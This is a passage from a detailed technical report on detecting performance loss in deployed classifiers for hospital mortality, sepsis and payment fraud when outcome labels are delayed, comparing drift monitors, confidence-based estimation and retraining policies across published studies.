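The error of the accuracy estimate rose with the calibration error, with a correlation of 0.96. For the tutoring data, the method must have estimated accuracy at about 90% and precision at about 89%, although the model was barely better than chance.

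These errors are averages over 1,000 windows of 500 cases, so they mostly measure the method's bias. Across single windows, two standard deviations came to about one point for accuracy, but 12 to 19 points for precision, recall and F1 on unemployment, which affected only 3% to 5% of people. A window of 500 contains about 20 unemployed people, too few for a precise estimate even with perfect scores. The same difficulty would arise with fraud.

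Newer methods rely less on the scores and more on explicit assumptions about what has changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the frequency of the outcome and a few of the inputs have changed together, and shows that accuracy can then be worked out from unlabelled data under certain conditions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) compares this approach with a new method, using a linear model and covariate shift in only a few inputs. The new method had a detection power of 0.848, compared with about 0.14 for the existing methods, which did worst when performance had changed a lot. A method that suits one kind of shift can therefore work poorly on a slightly different one.

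### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

In scenario 2 of the first section, the true rate in group B fell from 90% to 50% and every score stayed the same. Confidence-based performance estimation still puts accuracy and precision at 90% each, but the true figures are 82% and 50%. The interval for precision, 86% to 94%, does not contain the true value. Difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence also put accuracy at 90%, because their estimates change only when the scores do.

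Garg and colleagues prove that this problem affects every possible method. Suppose a team knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new data except the labels. The team can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if just one P(Y|X) for that data is consistent with this knowledge and the team's assumptions.

In outline, if only one version is possible, the team can use it to calculate the accuracy directly. If two are possible, the outcome is more likely under version 1 than under version 2 for some inputs, and a classifier that predicts the outcome for exactly those inputs is more accurate under version 1. The team's data are the same under both versions, so they can't calculate from the data which accuracy is right.

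Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, since a team that knew the new P(Y|X) could predict the more likely class for every input. Every estimator also depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. Assuming covariate shift leaves one version of P(Y|X), and assuming a base-rate shift leaves another. In the previous section, the same scores gave an accuracy of 90% under the first assumption and 85.5% under the second. Garg and colleagues accept that their own method must fail for some shifts. In a simple model where they could prove that it works, it overestimated accuracy once they narrowed the range of one input.

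Supporters of confidence-based estimation accept this result. Kivimäki and colleagues write that no estimator can work when P(Y|X) changes and that confidence-based ones should be used only where nobody expects such a change. They claim only that if the scores remain calibrated on the new data, average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and becomes more precise with more cases.

When a model is calibrated, 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other level. If new cases include more at 0.6 and fewer at 0.9, a calibrated model's overall accuracy is still its average confidence across those cases. In a window of 500 cases, the standard deviation of this average is at most 2.2 points. Estimating accuracy this way therefore depends on keeping the scores calibrated.

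The disagreement is therefore about how often models stay calibrated. *Validation is not enough* found that the calibration slope fell in all four systems, but the stable kidney-injury models in Germany show that calibration can last for years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* argues that the method is circular, because calibration deteriorates when P(Y|X) changes. The estimates then usually become too optimistic, just when an accurate assessment matters most. The supporters' condition is also hard to apply, because a hospital that suspects a change in P(Y|X) has more need of the estimate but cannot trust it.

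### Recalibrating by reweighting

Covariate shift can break calibration without any change in P(Y|X), as it did for logistic regression, because cases with the same score can have different true risks. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to two kinds of patient, younger ones with a true risk of 10% and older ones with a true risk of 50%. If there are equal numbers of each, 30% have the outcome and the score is calibrated. If older patients become 80% of this group, 42% have the outcome, so a score of 0.3 is too low even though no patient's risk has changed.

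Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that covariate shift can damage calibration only in this way. A score stays as well calibrated as before if and only if the average true risk among cases with that score stays the same. Even a large change in the mix of patients does no harm if this average holds at every score. If the model in the example had given the two kinds of patient scores of 0.1 and 0.5, no change in their numbers would have affected its calibration.

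Reweighting, described in the previous section, can repair such damage if the analyst recalculates how often the outcome occurs at each score from the weighted cases. In the example, the younger patients' share of the group fell from 50% to 20%, so each younger patient in the old data counts 0.4 times and each older patient counts 1.6 times. The weighted frequency is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 50% = 42%, so the analyst replaces the score of 0.3 with 0.42. The analyst then uses the corrected scores in the formulas for expected true and false positives. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) covers this combination of calibration under covariate shift and confidence-based estimation.

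The weights can be unstable. If a type of patient makes up 20% of the new cases but only 5 out of 10,000 old ones, each of those five gets a weight of 400, and one unusual outcome among them would distort the result. If a type never occurred before, there are no old cases to reweight. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the inputs to catch cases unlike the old ones. Dong and colleagues avoid weights by training the model to keep the average risk at each score the same in both populations, but this also relies on the old labels, which are used to estimate every case's true risk.

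Reweighting also assumes the new inputs are correct, which made it inaccurate when the join failed in the churn experiment. It does not change the estimate in scenario 2, because the two groups are as common as before and every weight is 1. A small number of labels would correct the estimate. If the scores are right, about 45 of 50 flagged cases should have the outcome, but in scenario 2 only about 25 would.

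## Payment fraud: drift that leaves the scores unchanged

A card issuer has to wait one to six months for confirmed fraud labels, and fraudsters change their methods in the meantime. By contrast, a hospital that doubts its sepsis model can get labels within days by reviewing about a hundred patient records.

Firms cope partly by updating their models often. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), fraud teams retrain and replace their models more frequently than other teams in the same business, because fraudsters keep adapting. Late labels limit how much this helps. If full labels take six months, a model retrained in December learns only how fraudsters behaved up to June.

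### Why evasion hardly moves the scores

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* distinguishes two kinds of attack. In poisoning, attackers corrupt the records used to train the next model, and late labels make it more likely that bad records will enter a retraining batch unnoticed. In evasion, fraudsters copy the behaviour of genuine customers. If they copied it perfectly, the mix of payments would stay the same and no monitor could detect the change without labels, as the first section explains.

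Because fraud is rare, a score monitor can miss evasion even when the evasion is imperfect. Suppose a bank processes a million payments a month, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 4,000 payments, 3,000 of them fraudulent, so it catches 60% of all fraud. Then the people behind those 3,000 payments learn to imitate regular customers, and their payments score close to zero. The model now catches no fraud, but only 0.3% of payments have moved. The population stability index is about 0.004 with one bin for flagged payments and another for the rest, and about 0.0002 with ten equally full bins. Both values are far below the common alert threshold of 0.2.

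Staff who count alerts would notice this, since the number of flagged payments would drop from 4,000 to 1,000. But if the old fraudsters carry on as before and newcomers add 3,000 fraudulent payments that also score close to zero, the model still flags 4,000 payments a month. It now catches only 3,000 of 8,000 frauds, or 37.5%. Neither the alert count nor a count of uncertain predictions, such as MD3's, would reveal this.

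### Drift injected into payments and loans

In April 2026, Solozobov published two preprints that test monitors by injecting drift into real records. The one on payments uses the public IEEE-CIS data set of 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a deliberately simple model, a logistic regression, on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day periods. The monitors tracked three proxies: the distribution of scores, the distributions of 52 inputs, and the model's uncertainty. Each kind of injected drift grew stronger with each period.

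- **Covariate drift.** Solozobov added random noise to the payment amount and two other columns, and left the labels alone. The noise grew from 0.3 to 2 standard deviations.
- **Mixed drift.** This combined slightly weaker noise in the same columns with altered labels, which cut the fraud rate to 1.0% in the fifth month.
- **Concept drift.** Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the frauds as genuine and did not touch the inputs. By the fifth month the fraud rate was 0.2% instead of 3.4%.

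The monitors detected covariate and mixed drift in all five months but concept drift in none. Under concept drift, every proxy had the same value as in the undisturbed data. The table gives the model's true F1 score and the population stability index of its scores, which can be calculated from Solozobov's rescaled figures.

| Injected drift | F1, month 1 | F1, month 3 | F1, month 5 | Index, month 1 | Index, month 3 | Index, month 5 |
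|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Covariate | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.123 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.041 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Concept | 0.162 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The perfect detection rate for covariate and mixed drift came mostly from the inputs, whose index was between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the alarm level of 0.25. The index for the scores passed 0.2 only in months 4 and 5 under covariate drift, and only in month 5 under mixed drift.

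The alarms also had little relation to losses in the classifier's performance. In month 1 the monitors detected covariate drift although F1 had not fallen. In month 5 the scores shifted more under covariate drift than under mixed drift, but F1 was three times as high under covariate drift. Even with no injected drift, the index for the scores was between 0.07 and 0.12 every month. The successful evasion in the example above had an index of 0.004, which would be too small to detect against that ordinary variation.

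A bank could not have reproduced these detection rates either. Solozobov combined the proxies with the age and completeness of the labels into a single number, and counted a detection when that number was more than 0.05 below its value for the same month without injected drift. A bank has only one version of each month, so it cannot make this comparison. The number also fell to the lowest of Solozobov's three grades in months 4 and 5 without any injected drift, because half of its weight depends on the age and completeness of the labels.

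The second preprint repeats the experiment on 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, with a model trained on the loans of 2008 and monitored every year until 2018. This time covariate and mixed drift used the same noise, so only the labels could cause a difference between them. Solozobov found no difference between them in any proxy in any year. When 3% to 25% of the labels were wrong and the inputs were unchanged, every proxy had exactly the same value as on the undisturbed data.

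That result was guaranteed, because Solozobov changed neither the inputs nor the scores. Solozobov calls it a structural verification, and it is useful as one, because a difference would have meant that labels were leaking into the monitors. It cannot show how often real fraud drift leaves the inputs unchanged, because Solozobov chose in advance to keep them fixed.

The injected concept drift is also a poor imitation of evasion, which Solozobov says it represents. It relabels frauds as genuine, which makes fraud rarer. If Solozobov chose the relabelled frauds at random, every payment's chance of being fraudulent fell by the same factor, about 17 in the last month. The model would still catch the same share of the remaining frauds, and F1 collapsed because almost all of its alerts were now false. A bank in that position would annoy its customers but lose very little money. Fraudsters who evade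 a model cause missed frauds instead of false alerts.

The name "covariate drift" is also slightly misleading, because this drift changes P(Y|X). Noise changes a borrower's recorded income but not the borrower, so a given record now goes with a different risk. Solozobov acknowledges this and treats it as a standard simplification. The drift is more like the failed join in the churn example than the arrival of new customers.

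### What a longer wait for labels costs

Solozobov also simulated periods of 30 to 180 days with no new labels ("blind periods"). The output is a "sufficiency" score between 0 and 1 for the evidence a bank has about its model. It combines how complete the labels are, how recent they are, how reliable the model is, and how well the old data represent the new.

| Drift | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
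|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
| Covariate | 0.484 | 0.346 | 0.224 | 0.020 |
| Mixed | 0.466 | 0.290 | 0.160 | 0.013 |
| Concept | 0.424 | 0.242 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

This simulation starts from the first month's values and applies decay formulas, without processing any payments. One formula reduces the labels' freshness by 2% a day. The finding that concept drift does the most damage follows from the formulas, as does the suggestion to verify some labels at least every 30 days, which Solozobov presents as a hypothesis. A bank that chose a slower decay would get a longer interval.

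A simulation from May 2026 measures the harm from delay more directly, though its subject is mental health. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) used a survey of technology workers to train a classifier that predicts whether a person has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They then built a causal model of the survey, a set of equations for how each answer depends on others, and used it to generate new respondents. In their scenario, people whose condition interferes with their work become less and less likely to seek professional help. The researchers weakened the link between interference and treatment by 2.5% at a time, down to half its strength, without changing the distribution of the inputs.

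Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It crossed their safety limit of 0.7 when the link had weakened by about 35%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. They ran three kinds of input monitor during the decline:

- Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three inputs that mattered most to the classifier never came close to an alarm.
- A reconstruction test, which checks whether the inputs still vary together as before, raised no alarm either.
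- A distance between the old and new distributions of each of the 22 inputs exceeded its limit in 14 of 21 checks. The first of these alarms came when precision had hardly moved, at 0.777.

Lafrance and colleagues call the distance monitor's alarms sporadic and attribute them to sampling noise, which is plausible with 22 inputs and 500 respondents per check. But the monitor raised an alarm in two checks out of three, and it would have been just as noisy without drift. A monitor like that is close to useless, and a team would soon switch it off.

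They also ran a detector that does use labels and raises an alarm when precision is more than five points below its starting value. At 300 people a day, each step of the simulation took 1.7 days and the whole run about five weeks.

| Label delay | First alarm in the simulation | When the first alarm would come in a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| One week | Day 17 | Day 17 |
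| One month | None | About day 40 |
| One year | None | About day 375 |

The detector "never" fired at the two longer delays because the simulation ended first. The last column adds the delay to the date of the first alarm. At 300 people a day, a one-month delay means a failing model scores about 9,000 more people, and a one-year delay means it scores about 110,000 more.

Lafrance and colleagues propose stress-testing classifiers before deployment instead. They weakened the link between each of the five most important inputs and the label, one at a time, and the classifier failed only when they weakened the link for the answer about interference with work. A team that knows this can check that relation first when labels arrive. The method works only if someone thinks of the right scenario, which is harder when fraudsters are inventing new ones.

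### PRODEM: a second model that predicts errors

Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard tried to estimate a fraud model's errors before the labels arrive. (Akshay Sethi is not the Sethi who proposed MD3.) Their method, PRODEM, described in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, trains a second model on the fraud model's actual mistakes, whereas the confidence-based estimation described in the previous section relies on the fraud model's own scores.

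1. Train the fraud model on the first two months of data. In the experiments this was a set of 150 decision trees.
2. Run it on the third month and use the labels to mark each prediction as right or wrong.
3. Train the second model on that month to do two things at once, reproduce the fraud model's output and predict whether the output is wrong. The second model is a larger neural network, because it does not have to answer while a customer waits at the till.
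4. Run both models on new payments. If the fraud model flags a payment and the second model predicts an error, count a false positive. If the fraud model lets a payment through and the second model predicts an error, count a missed fraud.
5. Raise an alarm if the estimated false positives rise more than 25% above their baseline, if the ratio of false to true positives does the same, or if the estimated share of fraud value caught drops below three quarters of its baseline.

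Sethi and colleagues tested this on two proprietary data sets from a payment network, each covering nine months. One has more than three million card transactions a month and a fraud rate of 0.42% among approved payments. The other has about five million scored accounts a month, 0.91% of them fraudulent. The test period was months four to nine, numbered 1 to 6 in the table.

The experiments compared PRODEM with four monitors that need no labels: a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the 20 most important inputs, a divergence measure on the inputs, and two measures of the fraud model's uncertainty (its highest class probability and its entropy). Only the two uncertainty measures make a prediction for each case, so the comparison of predicted errors leaves out the other two monitors.

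| | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted errors that were real errors, PRODEM | 66% | 68% |
| Same, best uncertainty measure | 51% | 45% |
| Real errors that the method predicted, PRODEM | 64% | 65% |
| Same, best uncertainty measure | 48% | 49% |
| First alarm, PRODEM | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| First alarm, the four other monitors | Months 5 to 6 | Months 5 to 6 |
| Rise in false positives, months 1 to 6, actual | 201% | 173% |
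| Same, estimated by PRODEM | 170% | 144% |
| Fall in share of fraud value caught, actual | 55.6% | 32.4% |
| Same, estimated by PRODEM | 34.1% | 51.3% |

PRODEM raised its alarm one or two months before the others and tracked the rise in false positives well. Its estimates of the fraud value caught were much rougher, too high for transactions and too low for accounts. The formula printed for that measure also divides by the value of all true fraud, which a bank would not know until the labels arrived.

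In practice, a bank may not get the lead of one or two months. The second model was trained on labels from the third month, and the test began at the start of the fourth. With a four-month delay, those labels would be complete at the end of test month 4, just as PRODEM gave its alarm. With a six-month delay, they would be complete only when the test period ended. A bank could train the second model on older data, but Sethi and colleagues did not test how well it would then work.

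The results also call for caution because each of the two data sets degraded only once, and neither has a stable period long enough to measure false alarms. It is also odd that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reacted so late. With millions of cases a month and a limit of p < 0.01, such a test normally rejects stability almost at once, as it did on Cloudera's forest records. The comparison may therefore depend on how the researchers sampled the data or combined the 20 results.

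PRODEM's main limit is that it relies on future errors resembling past ones. Its second model always returns the same chance of an error for the same inputs, whatever fraudsters are doing that month. PRODEM's estimate would therefore not have changed in scenario 2 of the first section, and Sanderink's proof about pooled error estimates applies to this design. The second model would also give a low chance of error to a new type of fraud that resembles genuine payments, because the classifier was nearly always right about such payments in the month when the second model was trained.

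### Whether real drift changes the inputs

PRODEM's estimate of false positives can rise only if the inputs change, and it recovered more than four fifths of the actual rise in both data sets. Most of the extra false positives from these two fraud models therefore came with a change in the inputs. The remainder could be drift confined to P(Y|X) or ordinary estimation error. The results for missed fraud, where evasion would show, are too rough to support a similar conclusion.

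Even a benchmark on real data may not settle how common this is. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found 61 publications on detectors that never need labels. They judged ten methods suitable and described well enough to rebuild, and ran seven of them on 11 real data streams. They recommend three, depending on which measure matters most to the user. One of these, the Discriminative Drift Detector, trains a classifier to distinguish recent data from older data and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

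All seven detectors use only the inputs, so they share the blind spot described in the first section, as Lukats and colleagues acknowledge. Their 11 data streams cannot show how often real drift falls into it. Only one stream has both exact drift dates and stable periods in which to count false alarms. It comes from a trap that records insects' wing beats, and researchers created the drift by changing the temperature. Temperature affects how fast insects beat their wings, and the wing beats are the inputs, so this drift came with a change in the inputs. Four more streams come from the same trap. The other six, which include electricity prices, weather and poker hands, have no reliable record of what changed and when, and none of the 11 concerns fraud.

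When a stream's drift dates are unknown, researchers usually judge a detector by the accuracy of a classifier that is reset after every alarm. Lukats and colleagues point out that this rewards frequent alarms, and that retraining at fixed intervals without a detector can beat sophisticated methods. Their classifiers also received each label immediately after the prediction, which isn't possible for card issuers.

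The inputs in the Lending Club loan data changed greatly even without artificial drift. The index for the inputs was above 0.5 every year from 2009, and all four of Solozobov's proxies were over their limits every year from 2012. The default rate also rose, from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but the size of the score shift did not follow it. The index for the scores peaked at 1.03 in 2013, when 16% of borrowers defaulted, and was 0.82 in 2017. A lender using these monitors would have had a constant alarm, and adding Solozobov's artificial drift raised the overall alarm level in only one year of ten.

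It is also unclear from those figures whether borrowers with the same details had become riskier or the lender had accepted riskier people. Inputs often change even when nothing is wrong. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to the business. P(Y|X) can also change while the inputs stay the same, as happened in Ericsson's router data (see the section on spam).

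This evidence is too limited to estimate how often fraud drift leaves the scores unchanged. The Mastercard data suggest that much of the harmful fraud drift shows up in the inputs, but they cover only one company and two failures. The evidence probably also overrepresents visible drift, because researchers who develop monitors that work without labels have less reason to publish cases in which those monitors raised no alarm.

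### Signals that arrive before the final label

Fraud teams do get some labels during the wait. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, describe how investigators check a small number of alerts by hand, while labels for most payments come later. These early labels would quickly reveal scenario 2 but not evasion, because investigators check the payments that the model flags, and successful evaders' payments aren't flagged.

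Early complaints from cardholders do cover those payments. If 20% of frauds are normally reported within a week and customers have reported 300 from last week, the bank can expect about 1,500 in total. Solozobov lists this method among seven kinds of proxy but did not test it, and warns that it fails if reporting patterns change. A new banking app that notifies customers of every payment would prompt earlier complaints, which would look like a rise in fraud.

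Meta has used a related method for customers who do not pay, where the outcome is known only weeks or months later and behaviour may drift in the meantime. *Mind the Gap* describes models that learn from temporary labels derived from signals observed after the transaction. These labels are less accurate than the final ones but more recent, so using them adds some noise but reduces bias from drift. In a test on live traffic, the method produced a statistically significant increase in revenue. Such signals can reflect a change in P(Y|X) that does not show up in the scores, because they arise after the model has made its prediction and depend partly on what the customer then does.

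## Hospital mortality in Toronto: letting a score shift trigger model updates

In Cloudera's forest-cover experiment, a test on the classifier's scores triggered retraining at all 13 steps, although only three needed it. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tried a more careful version of the idea on hospital records. They trained a model to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks, and updated it when its scores shifted. They simulated this on past records, so it did not affect any patient's care.

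The records cover 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. (Healthcare in Europe's *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals* gives this figure as encounters, not patients, and some patients were probably admitted more than once.) The model is a neural network that takes 91 inputs, mostly laboratory results, and returns a new score for each patient every 24 hours. Subasri and colleagues trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

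### How the monitor compared scores

Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring library, describes the usual procedure for complicated data. The analyst compresses each case to a few numbers, computes a statistic that should be small if nothing has changed, and then tests whether that statistic is too large to be due to chance. In Toronto, the monitor used only the mortality model's output probabilities, so the model itself did the compressing, as in black-box shift estimation (see the section on churn).

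The statistic was the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel, a function that rates how similar two cases are. It is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If both windows come from the same distribution, new patients resemble the reference patients about as much as the reference patients resemble one another, and the result is close to zero. An analyst can estimate how large a value chance can produce by shuffling the patients between the windows many times and recomputing the result each time.

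In the two-group example from the first section, two cases can be given a similarity of 1 if they are from the same group and 0.2 if they are from different groups. When group B grows from 20% to 40% of cases, the average similarity is 0.744 within the old window, 0.616 within the new one and 0.648 between them, so the squared discrepancy is 0.064. In scenario 2, where only the true rate in group B changes, the squared discrepancy is zero. Unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the kernel test can compare several numbers per patient at once, but both tests miss a change in the true rate when the numbers they compare stay the same.

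Subasri and colleagues chose this combination by experiment. They created artificial shifts by adding random noise to the inputs and by swapping values between inputs, then tried four ways of compressing the data with several tests. Using the kernel test to compare model outputs worked best. As in the tests of MD3, every artificial shift changed the inputs, so the experiment did not cover drift confined to P(Y|X). It also counted detecting any change as a success, whether or not the change was harmful.

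*Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, an earlier preprint of the study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, defines a harmful shift as a statistically significant one. By that definition, any shift the monitor flags is harmful. Yet the preprint reports a harmless one, since the monitor flagged patients aged 45 to 64 and the AUROC did not fall.

### What the monitor flagged and missed

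The researchers compared groups of patients they expected to differ. They also ran the monitor over time with a 14-day rolling window, because the average stay was just under two weeks. The table's figures come from the 2025 article, except for the performance figure in the second row, which comes from the preprint.

| Change | Did the monitor find a shift? | What happened to the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
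| Model from community hospitals used in academic ones | Yes | −0.05 for patients aged 65 or over, +0.07 for younger ones |
| Model from academic hospitals used in community ones | No | −0.01 overall |
| Fewer BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory diseases, −0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory diseases, −0.16 for digestive diseases |
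| More sensitive troponin test (a marker of heart damage) at two hospitals | No | Not reported |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No | No separate figure |
| April 2020 | Yes | No separate figure |

The two results for the pandemic are compatible. April 2020 fell during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, and a two-week window contained mostly patients from that period. Pooling them with patients from quieter months diluted the change too much for the test to detect it. A hospital that tested its scores only once or twice a year could have missed the first wave in the same way.

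The laboratory shifts came from doctors ordering fewer tests, which does not necessarily mean the patients had changed. (One sentence in the article puts the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, but the next reverses the order.) Staff could have traced both shifts by counting tests in the laboratory's records. The lack of a detected shift after the troponin upgrade is harder to judge. The new test may have made little difference to the scores, but the main article does not report whether predictions got worse.

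Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they identified lowered the overall AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), or both. AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall and depends on how common the outcome is. When the community model was used in academic hospitals, AUPRC fell by 0.26 for younger patients although their AUROC rose, and fewer deaths in that group could explain this. The largest falls in the table are for individual diagnosis groups, picked from sixteen, and some of those groups are small. Overall changes in the preprint were much smaller, and the worst was a fall of 0.04 in AUROC for the move from community to academic hospitals.

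### The update experiment

In the simulation, the researchers tested the scores every day from March 2019 to August 2020. They compared a locked model with models updated at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days and models updated after an alarm. After an alarm, they retrained the model either on recent patients or on all patients to date.

Updating after alarms did better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were an update "every 120 days" with data from the previous 60 days, an alarm limit of p below 0.01, and 1,000 encounters per test. It is unclear how a model can update both after an alarm and every 120 days. In the preprint, Subasri and colleagues list 120 days as an option for the length of the training period and 60 days as an option for the delay before labels become available. If that is what the two numbers mean, an alarm on 15 April 2020 would have led to retraining on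 patients from mid-October to mid-February, almost all of whom arrived before the pandemic, so the update could not have taught the model much about COVID-19. If the article's wording is taken literally, the training data would have run from mid-February to mid-April, with many of the latest outcomes still unknown.

The comparison also favoured the trigger. The researchers tuned the length of the training period, the label delay, the alarm limit, the sample size and the number of training passes. They describe no separate tuning period, so they seem to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months they used for evaluation. For fixed-interval updating, they tried only four intervals, all much shorter than 120 days. In a fairer test, they would have chosen all the settings on data from 2019 and compared the policies in 2020. They would also have included a model updated as often as the triggered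 one but on random dates, to show whether the timing of the alarms mattered. With a test every day and a limit of 0.01, chance alone would produce about five alarms in 18 months.

For the pandemic, the article prints an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This is almost certainly wrong. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored 0.56 at most, barely better than guessing. If the updated model had reached 0.87, the highest value the article gives for any disease group, the locked one would have been at 0.43, worse than guessing. A decimal point may have slipped, but the text does not settle what the number should be. (The standard deviation does not help, since it measures variation between training runs with different random starting weights and not between hospitals or periods.)

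In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) predicted the same outcome, death within 14 days, from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Verma and Razak worked on both studies. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data up to mid-2017, locked it, and found little or no loss of performance in any half-year from 2018 to 2021. A bad month might not show up in half-year results, and the two studies' models differ. But updating a model that hardly deteriorated while locked could not produce a gain of 0.44, and perhaps not much gain at all.

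### Updating on a schedule

Retraining on a schedule instead of a trigger can work well when labels arrive quickly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulates five years of predicting which children a hospital will admit, an outcome staff usually know the same day. A locked model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a model retrained every week ended at 0.838. Over the whole period, AUROC averaged 0.843 with weekly or fortnightly retraining and 0.844 with monthly retraining. The locked model's calibration deteriorated more than its ranking, and weekly retraining prevented this too. In a case like this, a hospital could retrain every month without monitoring the scores.

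Retraining can also make little difference. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, resistance rates stayed fairly stable, and the original model, a fully retrained one and an incrementally updated one gave similar results in 2023. Retraining took only about a minute of computing, so unnecessary retraining did no harm there.

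Updating a model can worsen its predictions for other patients, so an unnecessary alarm can leave a hospital with a worse model than it had before. In Toronto, long training on recent patients made the neural network lose what it had learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. As more data from community hospitals was added, predictions for academic hospitals also got steadily worse.

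### What an alarm can start before labels arrive

The case for a label-free trigger is that waiting for labels takes too long, but *Flexible and Efficient* acknowledges that teams can hardly avoid labels when they retrain. A team that retrains right after an alarm can use only older cases that already have labels, often from before the change, as with the fraud models in the previous section.

In their preprint, Subasri and colleagues point out that deaths are rare, so a fall in measured performance can take months to show. This is a fair point about short windows. In the data used by Nguyen and colleagues, about 18,000 patients arrived per half-year and about 4% of them died within 14 days, which makes about 55 deaths in two weeks. The margin of error for an AUROC of 0.85 is then about 0.06 either way, enough to hide a fall of 0.04. Over 60 days there would be about 240 deaths, and the margin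 would shrink to about 0.03. But a hospital that can retrain on 60 days of labelled patients can also use them to check whether the locked model has become worse, which is better evidence than the score alarm.

Some teams base model updates on measured performance from the start. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, researchers updated models of surgical complications at US veterans' hospitals when performance drifted, and followed the results over ten years.

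Before labels arrive, the easiest response to an alarm is to check whether a laboratory test has changed, a data feed has failed or a ward has closed. In Toronto, such checks would probably have explained both laboratory shifts within a day. Staff can also ask for some labels early. For example, doctors can review a sample of records for sepsis, and a bank can send some payments to its investigators. When the label is death within 14 days, there is little to do but wait two weeks.

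In the meantime, the hospital can limit the harm by pausing the alerts, as Michigan did in 2020, or by having a doctor confirm each one. If the model is still working well, though, nobody benefits from it during a pause.

A rollback restores the previous version of the model. It makes sense if the scores shifted just after an update or a software change, because the old version has a record of measured performance and the new one does not. It would not have helped in April 2020, when the patients had changed and the old version had not been trained on COVID-19 patients either.

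Even after the labels arrive, a team has to check that the retrained model is better than the old one. *ExLightNet*, a system that detects attacks on networks of home-care sensors, compares each newly trained model with the one in use and switches only if the new model has better recall and F1 on labelled validation data. With this rule, an unnecessary alarm uses some computing time but doesn't replace the current model with one that scores worse on that data.

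### D3M: alarms only when models disagree

Nguyen and colleagues try to solve a different problem, alarms set off by harmless shifts. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), relies on many different classifiers being able to fit the same training data equally well. Suppose one model of hospital deaths relies mainly on age and another on kidney function. Both may predict survival for nearly everyone under 50 but disagree about patients over 85, and when they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. If many models that fit the training data equally well disagree more about new patients than about old ones, the training data no longer determine what to predict for the new ones.

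Training thousands of complete models would be expensive, so D3M gets its alternatives from a single network:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of one fixed output. The average of this distribution is the deployed model.
2. **Calibrate.** The method takes a batch of held-out cases from the original population, without labels, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. It computes how often each set disagrees with the deployed model and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives the normal range.
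3. **Deploy.** The method computes the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new cases in the same way. It raises an alarm if this is above, say, 95% of the values from step 2, which sets the intended false alarm rate at 5%.

The method needs no training data after deployment, which matters for hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every device. But it has to be built into the network during training, so a hospital could not add it to a model like Epic's.

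In practice, D3M is closer to an ordinary uncertainty monitor than its description suggests. Each alternative prediction is a random draw from the network's probabilities. If the network gives a patient a 10% risk of death, the deployed model predicts survival and about one draw in ten disagrees. With the setting Nguyen and colleagues used for the hospital data, the average disagreement rate is exactly one minus the model's average confidence, and taking the highest rate from 5,000 draws adds a margin for chance. D3M should therefore react in much the same situations as the confidence-based accuracy estimates in the section on clinical risk models.

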